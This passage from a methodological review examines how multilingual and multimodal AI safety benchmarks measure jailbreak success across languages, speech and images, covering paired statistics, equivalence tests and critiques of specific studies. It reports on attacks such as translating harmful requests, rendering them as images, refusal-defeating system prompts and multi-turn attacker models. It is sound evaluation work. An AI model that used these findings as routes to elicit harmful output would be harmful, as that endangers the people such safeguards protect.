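Labelling only the flagged responses saves this effort but can create a false gap between languages. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the invented example, this gives 7% for the other language and 9% for English, although the true rate is 10% in both. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed, so the language in which it misses more looks safer.

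Human annotators also have to apply the same standard across formats. When all the responses are in English, the same people can label them without knowing whether each request was typed, spoken or shown as an image. Across languages, bilingual annotators can label a shared set of English responses along with those in their own language. If the Telugu team is stricter than the Japanese team on the shared set, part of the difference between the Telugu and Japanese results may come from the annotators rather than the judge or the model.

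## Analysing paired results

With a label for every response, an evaluator can compare formats request by request. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, each once as typed text and once as speech, and gives usable harmful answers to 20 of the typed requests and 32 of the spoken ones. Even if every label is right, the strength of the evidence for a difference between formats depends on how many requests had the same outcome in both, which these totals don't show.

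### The 24 requests whose outcome changed

| | Speech: harmful | Speech: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: harmful | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Text: not harmful | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The 14 requests that drew harmful answers in both formats and the 162 that drew none add nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the other 24, which statisticians call discordant:

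difference = (18 − 6)/200 = 6 percentage points

The discordant requests also determine the precision of the estimate. If *b* requests drew harmful answers only as text, *c* only as speech, and there are *n* in total, then

standard error = √[(*b* + *c*) − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*] / *n* = √(24 − 0.72)/200 = 2.4 points

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 1.3 to 10.7 points.

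McNemar's test is the usual significance test for such data. If the format made no difference, each discordant request would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of 18 or more heads in 24 tosses is about 1.13%, and so is the chance of 6 or fewer. Adding them gives an exact p-value of about 0.023.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the common shortcut, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). Here it equals 6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.014. The shortcut is less accurate when few requests are discordant, so *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25.

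An analysis that ignores the pairing treats the typed and spoken requests as two separate groups of 200. Its standard error is 3.4 points and its p-value is about 0.07, so the same data no longer look significant. This analysis allows for the chance that one group contained easier requests, which can't happen when both groups contain the same requests. If a request's outcome as text were unrelated to its outcome as speech, only about 3 requests would have drawn harmful answers in both formats, and about 46 would have been discordant.

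The evaluator can run a paired test only if the data file identifies the seed request behind each response. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, kept the outcomes for 5,000 problems but didn't link them across conditions, so for its main equivalence claim it could compare only the averages of three runs.

### Running each variant more than once

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same request changes between runs. The study gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times across four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The response's label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once for 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model.

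Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label across five runs, partly because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single response matched the label from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is insufficient. That is true when judging a single request, but it is less of a problem for an average over many requests. A single run can make a request look more or less risky than it is, and these errors tend to cancel out in the average. The interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points already accounts for them.

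Repeated runs do make the average more precise, up to a point. With *k* runs of each variant,

variance of the average difference = (*V*ᵣₑq + *V*ᵣᵤₙ/*k*)/*n*

where *V*ᵣₑq is how much the true format effect varies between requests and *V*ᵣᵤₙ is the randomness between runs. Suppose the second accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the example. Five runs would then reduce the standard error from 2.4 points to 1.6, and ten to 1.5, but no number of runs could bring it below 1.4. Testing 1,000 requests once costs the same as testing 200 five times, and would reduce it to 1.1.

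Extra runs are more useful when the evaluator wants to know which requests are affected. Zhang, Patel and colleagues chose ten runs per variant for their ten-language study after simulating responses that shared one underlying pattern. That pattern explained 24% of the variation with one run and 73% with ten. They also found that responses varied more between runs in languages with little training data, so one run per variant is noisier there than in English.

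### Resampling whole requests

Running 200 requests ten times in each format produces 2,000 pairs of responses, but the pairs aren't independent because each request contributes ten of them. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.8 points in the example, roughly half the correct 1.5.

A bootstrap that resamples by seed request avoids this mistake. The evaluator draws 200 seed requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats. Each draw includes all the responses to that request, in every format, voice and run. The evaluator calculates the difference, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

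*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows how much accounting for pairing can matter. It compared six models answering questions directly with the same models inside scaffolds, programs that make a model work in steps or check its own answers. One scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Resampling by question gave a 95% interval from −1.2 to −0.2, which excludes zero, while an analysis that assumed independent groups gave −1.7 to +0.2, which includes it.

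### Testing many formats and models

An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons where nothing differs has a 64% chance of finding at least one p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the first by the number of tests, the second by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value is smaller than the one before it, the evaluator raises it to match.

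Suppose the evaluator in the example also tested images (p = 0.04) and Swahili (p = 0.30). The corrected p-value for speech would be 0.023 × 3 = 0.069, so none of the three gaps would be significant.

Whether a difference is significant after correction depends on which tests are grouped together. Zhou and colleagues' three positive refusal differences narrowly missed significance in the planned group of six tests, but their corrected p-values rose to at least 0.41 when all 46 tests in the run were included. Evaluators should therefore choose the group before seeing any results. For a large exploratory search, they can use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected proportion of findings that are false rather than the chance of any false finding.

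A significant gap in one model and a non-significant gap in another don't show that the models differ. In the same study, DeepSeek's refusal difference was 5.8 points larger in Spanish than in Chinese, with an interval that clearly excluded zero, while Gemini's was the same in both. The 95% interval for the direct comparison of the two models ran from −0.5 to 12.4 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

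### When a gap isn't significant

If the example had only 100 requests, with 9 harmful only as speech and 3 only as text, the gap would still be 6 points, but the p-value would be 0.15 and the interval would run from −0.7 to 12.7 points. The data would be consistent with both no gap and a gap of 12 points, so they would not show that speech is as safe as text.

To support a claim of equality, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice, then use two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the data rule out gaps that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the formats pass if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. In the original example, that interval runs from 2.0 to 10.0 points, so speech and text fail with a margin of ±3 points.

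Gringras set a margin of ±2 points in advance, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The scaffold that lowered safety by 0.8 points passed the equivalence test because the 90% interval for its effect, −1.19 to −0.30, was within the margin. The effect was also statistically significant, so it is probably real but too small to affect a deployment decision.

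A pooled result can also pass because large effects cancel out. A second scaffold, in which a critic reviews the answer, lowered the pooled score by only 0.8 points and also passed, but it lowered the score on a test of social bias by 7.6 points and raised the score on a test of truthfulness by 4.1. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test passed separately. An evaluator who wants to call two formats equivalent for each kind of harm therefore has to test each kind separately.

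Choosing the margin after seeing the data defeats the purpose of the test. The speech example would pass only with a margin of about 10 points or more, which shows only that the gap is probably smaller than 10 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such after-the-fact margins exclusion bounds and doesn't treat them as evidence of equivalence. The margin also has to be smaller than any effect the evaluator would care about. *The Deterministic Horizon* uses 5 points as both its margin and its threshold for a meaningful effect, and acknowledges that equivalence and a meaningful effect could therefore both hold.

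Equivalence tests need many requests. If *q* is the share of discordant requests, *m* the margin and the true difference zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *q*/*m*²

If 12% of pairs are discordant, as in the example, a margin of ±3 points requires about 1,140 requests and a margin of ±2 points about 2,570. Halving the margin quadruples the number of requests needed.

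*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would require only 1,855 requests for ±2 points. The value 0.842 suits a test with one limit, but an equivalence test can fail on either side, so 1,855 requests give about a 60% chance of passing rather than the stated 80%.

Singh's data also show why an evaluator should report both discordant counts along with the difference. Two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 maths problems. But only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second on 8.5%, so their results differed on nearly 18%.

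### Run settings that look like format effects

A paired test can show that two conditions differ, but the format may not be the only thing that changed. Using the same settings for every format would solve this in principle, but some settings are hidden or affect the formats unequally even when they are identical.

For example, a limit on response length can make a format look safer if that format leads to longer answers. A refusal usually fits within a short limit, but a harmful answer may lose the part that makes it usable. Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of responses, and that this share differed by 6.8 points across their language combinations. That difference could create a safety gap of up to the same size, which is larger than most of the refusal differences in the study. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the share cut off to 0.8% overall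 and 0.4–1.9% across combinations.

Token limits can also affect models unequally. In part of Gringras's study, 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's logged responses used at least 1,000 of the 1,024 available tokens, compared with 1.7% of GPT-5.2's. Reporting the share of cut-off responses for each model and format makes this problem easy to spot.

Reasoning settings can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Grok with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses.

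| Grok versions | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| With reasoning | 10.0 | 6.8 |

English was less safe both with and without reasoning. But an evaluator who tested English with reasoning and Bengali without it would find 10.0% for English and 18.8% for Bengali, and conclude that Bengali was less safe. This could easily happen if, for example, a developer's speech interface offers no reasoning mode.

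System prompts, the instructions that a developer adds before the user's message, can also differ between formats. A voice assistant's system prompt may ask for brief replies, which leave less room for harmful detail. Researchers can remove this difference by testing through the developer's programming interface with the same system prompt for every format. If they want to measure what users get, it is right to keep the difference and test the finished product.

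Providers may filter requests before they reach the model or responses before they reach the user. A filter that reads only typed text would miss a spoken request, so the resulting gap between text and speech would come from the filter rather than the model. Blocked requests therefore need their own label. They were rare in the Grok data, at 0.2% of requests in Swahili and 0.8% in Bengali.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Gringras's software failed to extract an answer from 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice responses through one provider, compared with 0.6% through two others. Gringras also had to discard 2,000 responses because an older Gemini model had produced them. An evaluator should record the provider and exact model version for each response, and send prompts in the different formats in random order over the same period so that an unannounced update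 affects all formats equally.

### When there is little room for a difference

A format can't lower a harmful-compliance rate that is already zero (a floor) or raise a refusal rate that is already 100% (a ceiling). GPT-5.4-mini was near both limits in Zhou and colleagues' study. It refused almost every request, and its rate of harmful answers was zero in seven of the nine language combinations and at most 1.1% in the other two. Harder requests might reveal an effect of language.

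Bootstrap confidence intervals also fail at these extremes. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals of 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. When a model refuses all 100, every bootstrap sample also gives 100%, so the interval has no width. In these cases the study uses a Wilson interval instead, which runs from 96% to 100%.

Comparing rates of rare harms requires far larger samples. By Kaur's calculations, 299 independent trials without a harmful answer can rule out a rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. But 520 trials without a harmful answer barely help to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the true rates were 0.01% for text and 0.1% for speech, an evaluator who tested 520 requests in each format would expect 0.05 harmful answers in text and 0.5 in speech, and would usually see none in either, despite the tenfold difference in rates.

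Even when the starting rate is not near 0% or 100%, it affects how large a gap looks. In Zhou and colleagues' results for harmful answers, two models rank differently on two common scales. One of these scales is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a harmful answer in one condition by the odds in the other. The odds are the share of harmful answers divided by the share of all other answers.

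| Model | Fully English | Both parts in Chinese | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 11.1% | +7.9 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 23.7% | +12.6 | 2.5 |

Mistral has the larger gap in percentage points, but Gemini has the larger odds ratio. The difference in points is the number of extra harmful answers per 100 requests, so it better measures what users get. The odds ratio makes it easier to compare changes from different starting rates, but it can make a tiny increase in a rare harm look large. Reporting the two original rates lets readers calculate either measure.

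Papers also use "odds ratio" for two different quantities. In the speech example, the ratio calculated from the totals is 1.7. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* divides one discordant count by the other, which gives 18/6 = 3 for the same example. The second ratio describes the change for individual requests and is usually further from 1, so a paper has to specify which one it reports.

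### Item response theory

Comparing many models in many languages raises a problem that exam designers know well. A score of 80% means less on an easy exam than on a hard one. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

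where *θ* is the student's ability and *β* the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is 1 unit higher, it is 73%, and the probabilities for 2 and 3 units are 88% and 95%. Making a question 1 unit harder therefore costs a strong student 7 points (from 95% to 88%) but an average one 23 points (from 73% to 50%).

In a safety test, the students are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a correct answer is a safe response. A hard request is one that few models handle safely.

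Differential item functioning occurs when an exam question is harder for one group than for another among students of equal ability. For example, a maths problem about cricket scores may be harder for children who have never seen the game than for others who are equally good at maths. A lower overall score for one group doesn't by itself show this, because the groups may differ in ability. A harmful request shows the same pattern if it is unusually hard for a model to handle safely in Bengali, after allowing for the model's overall safety and how hard Bengali requests are in general.

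### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to the MultiJail requests. For request *i*, model configuration *j* and language *L*, their model is

P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), with *x* = *α*ᵢ × [(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ(*L*)) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*(*L*) + *τ*ᵢ(*L*))]

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ*ⱼ | The configuration's general safety |
| *δ*ⱼ(*L*) | How much safer or less safe the configuration is in this language than in English |
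| *β*ᵢ | The request's hardness in English |
| *γ*(*L*) | The language's general difficulty |
| *τ*ᵢ(*L*) | The residual, or extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| *α*ᵢ | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero, so a configuration with *θ* = 2 responds safely 88% of the time to a request with *β* = 0 and *α* = 1. If Swahili's general difficulty is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, the rate falls to 82%. If this request also has a residual of 1.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 50%. Someone who compared only the 88% and the 50% would attribute the whole drop to Swahili in general, although most of it is specific to this request.

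The researchers collected about 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations, with ten runs per variant. The configurations come from only 16 underlying models, most of them tested at four sampling settings. GPT-5.2 scored the responses, and the researchers converted each score to a safe or unsafe label.

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, which contradicts the usual expectation that safety is worst in languages with little training data. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16, so testing some models under several settings didn't inflate the share. But DeepSeek's unsafe-response rate was only about 3% overall, so its ranking of languages may depend on small differences.

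The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, a different multilingual collection, and again found 22 such configurations, this time out of 53. The matching totals are partly a coincidence, because eight Grok configurations dropped out of the group and eight GPT ones joined it. The two tests are good evidence that English isn't always the safest language, but weaker evidence that the reversal is a stable property of particular models. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal.

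Translation quality correlated only weakly with the residuals, at about −0.10 on three of four automatic measures. The correlation was −0.01 for native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. But the average residual was 0.58 for translations they rated poor and 0.13 for those they rated good. Only 40 of the 945 were rated poor, so even a large effect on those would barely change the overall correlation.

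An evaluator can use a large residual to decide where to look, but not to determine what went wrong. The two largest in the data, 8.6 in Swahili and 8.2 in Bengali, are for the car-starting request whose Bengali version left out the theft. Models that answered the Bengali version may have been responding sensibly to a harmless question.

### The requests assumed to be equivalent

The data alone can't separate a language's general difficulty from the residuals. If *γ* for Swahili rises by 0.5 and every Swahili residual falls by 0.5, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. The analysis therefore needs anchor items, which are requests assumed to differ in difficulty between languages only because of each language's general difficulty. Fixing their residuals near zero sets the scale for the other items.

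Choosing anchors is somewhat circular, because finding requests that behave the same way across languages already requires a common scale. A standard selection method required anchors to behave consistently in all ten languages, so it found none among the requests with safe-response rates between 5% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues instead used the 40 requests in that range with the smallest average differences from English, and allowed their residuals to vary slightly around zero.

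They tested this method on simulated data where they knew which requests were equivalent. When half the requests had shifted in difficulty, with as many becoming harder as easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were wrong. When all the shifts were in the same direction, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. In a more realistic mixture, 27% were wrong, but they based that mixture on their own estimates, so it isn't an independent check.

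The one-directional case matters because translation could make many requests harder in the same way, for example by making them sound more formal. If the anchors share that shift, the analysis treats it as part of the language's general difficulty, and a request that translation didn't affect appears unusually easy. Native speakers can reduce this risk by checking the 40 anchors before the analysis, which is far less work than checking all 315 requests. Repeating the analysis with different anchors would show how much the residuals depend on the choice.

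## What published comparisons hold fixed and what they leave to vary

The right statistical test can't rescue a comparison in which something besides the format changed. Seven questions catch most such problems, and a reader can usually answer them from the paper:

- Do all formats use the same seed requests?
- Did someone check that each variant still asks for the same thing?
- Is the wrapper instruction the same in every format?
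- Did the evaluators test whether the model understood the requests?
- Did harmless requests go through the same conversions?
- Did people check the judge separately in each format?
- Does the analysis compare variants of the same request?

A "no" limits what a result can show. For example, an evaluation without a benign control can still show how many harmful answers each format draws, but not why refusals rose or fell.

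### The questions applied

Some evaluations change several formats at once. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan and colleagues) combines text, images, video and audio. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sends the same requests to six models, using whichever of those formats each model accepts. Three studies cross language with images: *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), *Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) and *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026). *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compares twelve South Asian languages. The table lists these alongside evaluations with simpler designs.

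| Evaluation | Formats | Requests and wrapper | Comprehension and benign control | Judge and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Patel and colleagues | Ten languages | Same seeds, but some translations changed the request | Comprehension audit for the Grok models | Ten runs per variant, with separate terms for request and language |
| TukaBench | English and seven African languages | Same seeds; translators corrected machine output | Separate label for off-topic responses | Human check in African languages but not in English |
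| SpeechJBB | Speech in one language or two | Same seeds; a native speaker checked recordings | Benign control; comprehension tests in single languages only | Empty replies count as refusals |
| Bin Safi | Ordinary and altered spellings | Same seeds | Multiple-choice comprehension test | Second judge looked for usable harm |
| VISAFE-EVAL | Text with eight image conditions | Same seeds; wrapper asks for detailed steps | Harmless typed questions, but no harmless rendered ones | Warnings count as refusals |
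| CSR-Bench | Picture with text, or one sentence | The sentence can state the danger more openly | Benign controls with two conflicting sets of results | Same judge for both versions |
| VLSBench | Picture with a question | No text version, apart from 200 captioned pairs | No way to tell a missed object from a missed danger | Warnings count as safe |
| Pan and colleagues | Text, image, video, audio and combinations | Same seeds; wrapper changes with the format | Comprehension test; no benign control | Human check pooled across formats |
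| Wang and colleagues | Text, image, audio and video | Same words in every format | Separate label for non-responsive outputs; no benign control | Human check of multi-turn responses only |
| Shi and colleagues | Ten languages, always with an image | Same seeds across languages, different seeds for the two kinds of pair | Benign control in each language | Human check in each language |
| Derner and Batistič | Seven languages, as text and image | Same seeds, no wrapper; spot checks of translations | Neither | Spot checks of the judge; no significance tests |
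| Ford and colleagues | English and Spanish, with and without an image | Human translation; separately written image versions | Neither | Different human raters for each language; analysis accounts for the request |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Twelve Indic languages | Human translation | 125 harmless prompts per language | Human check of 5% of the labels |

Nearly all of these evaluations reuse their seed requests across formats. The wording around an image is less consistent, because the image version often gains an instruction, loses an explicit purpose or comes from a different writer. Benign controls are common in the language studies but rare in studies that present requests as images. Human checks of the judge often pool responses from all formats, so they can't show whether the judge's errors differ between formats.

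### Omni-SafetyBench's 24 variants

Pan and colleagues took 972 harmful requests from five existing test sets, put each one into words and picked out its harmful key phrase. They presented these phrases as text, as generated pictures or videos, as images of the words, as clean or noisy speech, and in combinations of these. This gave 24 variants of each request, for 23,328 tests in total.

The generated images and videos needed the most correction. On the first attempt, two language models agreed that 80.6% of images and 73.5% of videos matched their key phrases. A second attempt raised these shares to 96.4% and 93.7%, and three people settled the remaining 96 cases. Speech recognition software returned exactly the right words for 98.4% of the clean synthetic speech and 95.2% of the noisy speech, and both shares reached 100% after corrections.

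These are good checks, but matching a key phrase doesn't ensure that the request stays the same. For example, a picture can match "scam letter" but also show a frightened pensioner who isn't in the original request.

The next table gives the percentage of understood requests that drew a harmful answer from five of the eleven models.

| Model | One format alone | Text plus one other | Text, sound and picture |
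|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

All eleven models gave harmful answers more often in the last column than in the first. Pan and colleagues conclude that safety weakens sharply as the combinations become more complex.

The combined variants change more than the format, though. Three of the four variants in the first column already use an image, a video or a recording, so moving away from typed text can't explain the rise by itself. VITA-1.5's large increase comes when typed text accompanies the picture or sound. The wording of that text varies, for example from "The image shows" to "The image and audio show". The most complex variants repeat the harmful phrase in the picture and the recording, which might make it easier to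 understand. Because each rate counts only understood requests, the three columns cover different sets of requests.

Some of the 24 variants match each other much more closely. For instance, clean and noisy speech with the same typed text differ only in the noise. Comparing such pairs request by request would show more about the effect of format than averaging whole groups does.

The worst variant also differs between models. Seven of the eleven did worst with sound and pictures together, but both Gemini 2.5 models did worst with noisy speech and text. VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6 did worst with images and text.

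Three people labelled 500 responses to check the judging. The majority vote of five AI judges matched theirs on harmfulness 89.6% of the time. The 500 responses average about 21 for each of the 24 variants, far too few to measure the judges' errors in each format.

### What the consistency score measures

Omni-SafetyBench combines harmful answers and refusals into one safety score for each variant. If *H* is the share of understood requests that drew a harmful answer and *R* the share that the model refused, then

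safety score = (1 − *H*)(1 + 0.5*R*)/1.5

The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards refusal heavily. A model that never refuses and never gives a harmful answer scores 0.67. One that refuses 80% of requests and answers the other 20% harmfully scores 0.75, although it's clearly more dangerous. The formula also doesn't reproduce all the published scores. It gives an average of about 0.69 for Gemini 3 Pro's rates, while the paper reports 0.78.

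The consistency score then measures how much the safety score varies between formats:

consistency = e^(−5*σ*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. A model with the same score in every format gets 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.61.

The consistency score measures the spread of a model's safety scores, not their level. Unified-IO2 has the highest consistency of the eleven models, 0.83, but an average safety score of just 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a consistency of 0.82 and an average of 0.78. Pan and colleagues make this difference clear by plotting the two scores together and labeling Unified-IO2 "consistently risky", but the consistency score could mislead readers if someone quotes it alone.

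The consistency score also depends on how many formats the evaluator includes. Suppose a model scores 0.8 in every format except one, where it scores 0.3. Its consistency is 0.34 with four formats and 0.61 with 24. The model is equally weak in that one format in both cases, but adding formats in which it does well raises its consistency score. Publishing each format's difference from typed text would avoid both problems.

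Counting only exact agreement across all versions makes a model look less consistent as more formats are added. In IndicSafe, only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all twelve languages. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all twelve would agree about 12% of the time. Some of this variation could come from random word choice and judge errors. Running the same prompts twelve times in one language would show how much.

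### How MUSE's scoring produces a gap

MUSE, a platform for running safety tests, keeps the wording of a request fixed and changes only its format, by drawing the words on an image, reading them aloud or combining the two as a video. Wang and colleagues used it to send 200 harmful requests to each model. The table gives the refusal rates in per cent for text, images and audio.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
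|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 71 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 96 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97 | 97 | 95 |

GPT-4o fully complied in none of its valid responses to images, compared with 3.0% of its responses to typed requests, so its 25-point drop may not indicate a serious weakness to images.

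MUSE labels each response as full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or non-responsive. The refusal rate counts only the two kinds of refusal. If a provider's content filter repeatedly leaves the output empty, MUSE labels it non-responsive. A blocked request therefore lowers the refusal rate as much as an answered one.

The other 29% of image responses could be non-responsive, partially compliant or a mixture, and the refusal rate doesn't show which. If they were all empty outputs, counting them as refusals or leaving them out would raise the image rate to 100%, and the 25-point drop would become a 4-point rise. If they were all partial compliance, images would be much more dangerous than text. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the 71% as a 29% rate of full compliance, but a reader who sees only the refusal table could easily do so.

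For the other five models, text and image refusal rates differ by at most 4 points, in both directions.

The evidence on MUSE's judge is mixed. On 1,175 single-turn responses, it agreed with a separate safety classifier about full compliance 98.3% of the time. In a sample of 140 multi-turn responses, it identified 94% of those that people labelled full compliance, but people gave that label to only 58% of the responses it labelled full compliance. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, and the results don't show separate error rates for text and images.

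MUSE also tested longer attacks, in which another model writes up to ten messages pursuing the same harmful goal. Wang and colleagues compared text-only attacks with attacks that changed format between messages. Switching formats did not clearly help the attack in any of the 24 paired comparisons. The 95% interval included zero in 18 of them, and the other six favoured text alone. The only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests was an 11.9-point fall in GPT-4o's rate of full compliance when the attack switched formats.

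This is useful evidence against the idea that switching formats generally makes an attack stronger, but it doesn't compare formats alone. The goal stays fixed, but the wording changes because the attacking model reacts to each response.

When the researchers included failed runs, they found no evidence that switching sped up these longer attacks for any model. Comparing only successful runs can be misleading. With one attack strategy against Claude Sonnet 4.6, successful runs needed 5.8 messages on average with text alone and 4.5 with switching, but the two averages cover different requests.

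### Do language and image effects add?

If the effects of language and image simply add, showing a request as an image changes the harmful-compliance rate by the same number of points in every language. Any departure from this is an interaction:

interaction = (image − text in the other language) − (image − text in English)

Derner and Batistič measured all four rates for three models. They translated harmful prompts from English into six languages, mostly with one machine translation system, and sent each prompt as text or as an image of the words. They repeated both with a system prompt designed to defeat refusals, giving four input modes. They used three random samples of 140 prompts each. The table compares English with Slovenian, without that system prompt. Rates are in per cent and the interaction is in percentage points.

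| Model | English text | English image | Slovenian text | Slovenian image | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 5 | 2 | 21 | +15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11 | 4 | 5 | 22 | +24 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2 | 3 | 9 | 29 | +19 |

If the effects were additive, GPT-4.1-mini's rate for Slovenian images would be about 6%, but it was 21%. The paper reports no significance tests, but a rough calculation that treats the 420 responses behind each rate as independent gives a margin of error of 5 or 6 points for the interactions, which are clearly larger than that. In Spanish, the interaction was only 0 to 9 points. Valencian varied most, with images adding 31 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 3 for Llama.

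The system prompt had no consistent effect either. It raised Llama's rate for Slovenian images from 22% to 29% but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate for Valencian images from 32% to 21%.

Bad translation can't easily explain the Slovenian result, because the text and image versions contain the same translation. Neither version had a wrapper instruction, which also makes them easier to compare. But without instructions, it's unclear what a model should do with an image. It might transcribe or translate the words, and the judge could count that as harmful because its definition of harmful included "inappropriate" responses. The only check the paper describes is a manual inspection of some labels. A separate label for transcriptions would show how much they affected the result.

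All 100,440 tests in Lingua-SafetyBench pair an image with a typed question. In text-dominant pairs, the question is harmful and the image is harmless. In image-dominant pairs, the image carries most of the harm and the question looks fairly innocent. At least two people reviewed each of the 145,440 candidate pairs. Shi and colleagues dropped 45,000 of them and corrected 18,563 of those they kept.

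The next table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses for seven model families.

| Kind of pair | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-dominant | 34.4 | 31.7 | −2.7 |
| Text-dominant | 44.1 | 47.9 | +3.8 |

The language difference changes sign, so there is an interaction of about 6.5 points. Three stronger models showed the same reversal, with differences of −3.1 and +12.2 points.

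The two rows are not comparable because they use different requests and different judge instructions. For image-dominant pairs, the judge, GPT-5, received the innocent-looking question and the response but not the picture, so it could easily miss an answer that was harmful only in context.

The comparison between languages is fairer, since each row uses the same requests in every language. The agreement between GPT-5, the judge, and people ranged from 91.4% in Finnish to 95.8% in English, a difference larger than the 2.7-point gap. But a judge that flagged too many responses in the other languages would raise the figures in both rows, so it couldn't easily produce differences with opposite signs. The same reversal also appeared with a second judge.

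The reversal may still come from weaker comprehension. Shi and colleagues suggest that models understand images less well in the eight other languages and therefore give fewer harmful answers, but they don't test comprehension separately. Some of the images contain no words, so comparing the language gap for those images with the gap for images of text would show whether misreading the text is responsible.

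The two language groups are also rather crude, since the second puts French, German and Spanish together with Finnish and Arabic. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe responses to 60.5% of text-dominant pairs in English, 61.1% in Spanish and 77.2% in Finnish.

Shi and colleagues also tested three models on the text-dominant pairs with the pictures removed or replaced, which gives a comparison within the same set of requests. Figures are the percentage of responses that were unsafe, and gaps are in percentage points.

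| Picture | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 28.2 | +9.0 |
| Random noise | 34.4 | 36.3 | +1.9 |
| Related, harmless picture | 43.8 | 47.9 | +4.1 |

Attaching random noise raised the unsafe rate by 15.2 points in English and Chinese but by only 8.1 points in the other languages, so the effects of noise and language aren't additive either. However, the text-only condition is flawed because the researchers had rewritten many questions to refer to the picture, and a model that received only the text might reply that the image was missing. Part of the increase could come from the request making sense again once an image is attached. A fair text-only version would need to describe the picture in words.

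The May 2026 study by Ford and colleagues found much smaller interactions. Experienced testers wrote 363 attack scenarios in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Two native speakers translated them into Mexican Spanish and a third reviewed the translations. Nine people rated the English responses and nine others rated the Spanish ones, for a total of 52,272 ratings. The table gives the percentage of ratings above the lowest point on a five-point harm scale.

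| Model | English text | English with image | Spanish text | Spanish with image | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 | +0.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 | +7.3 |
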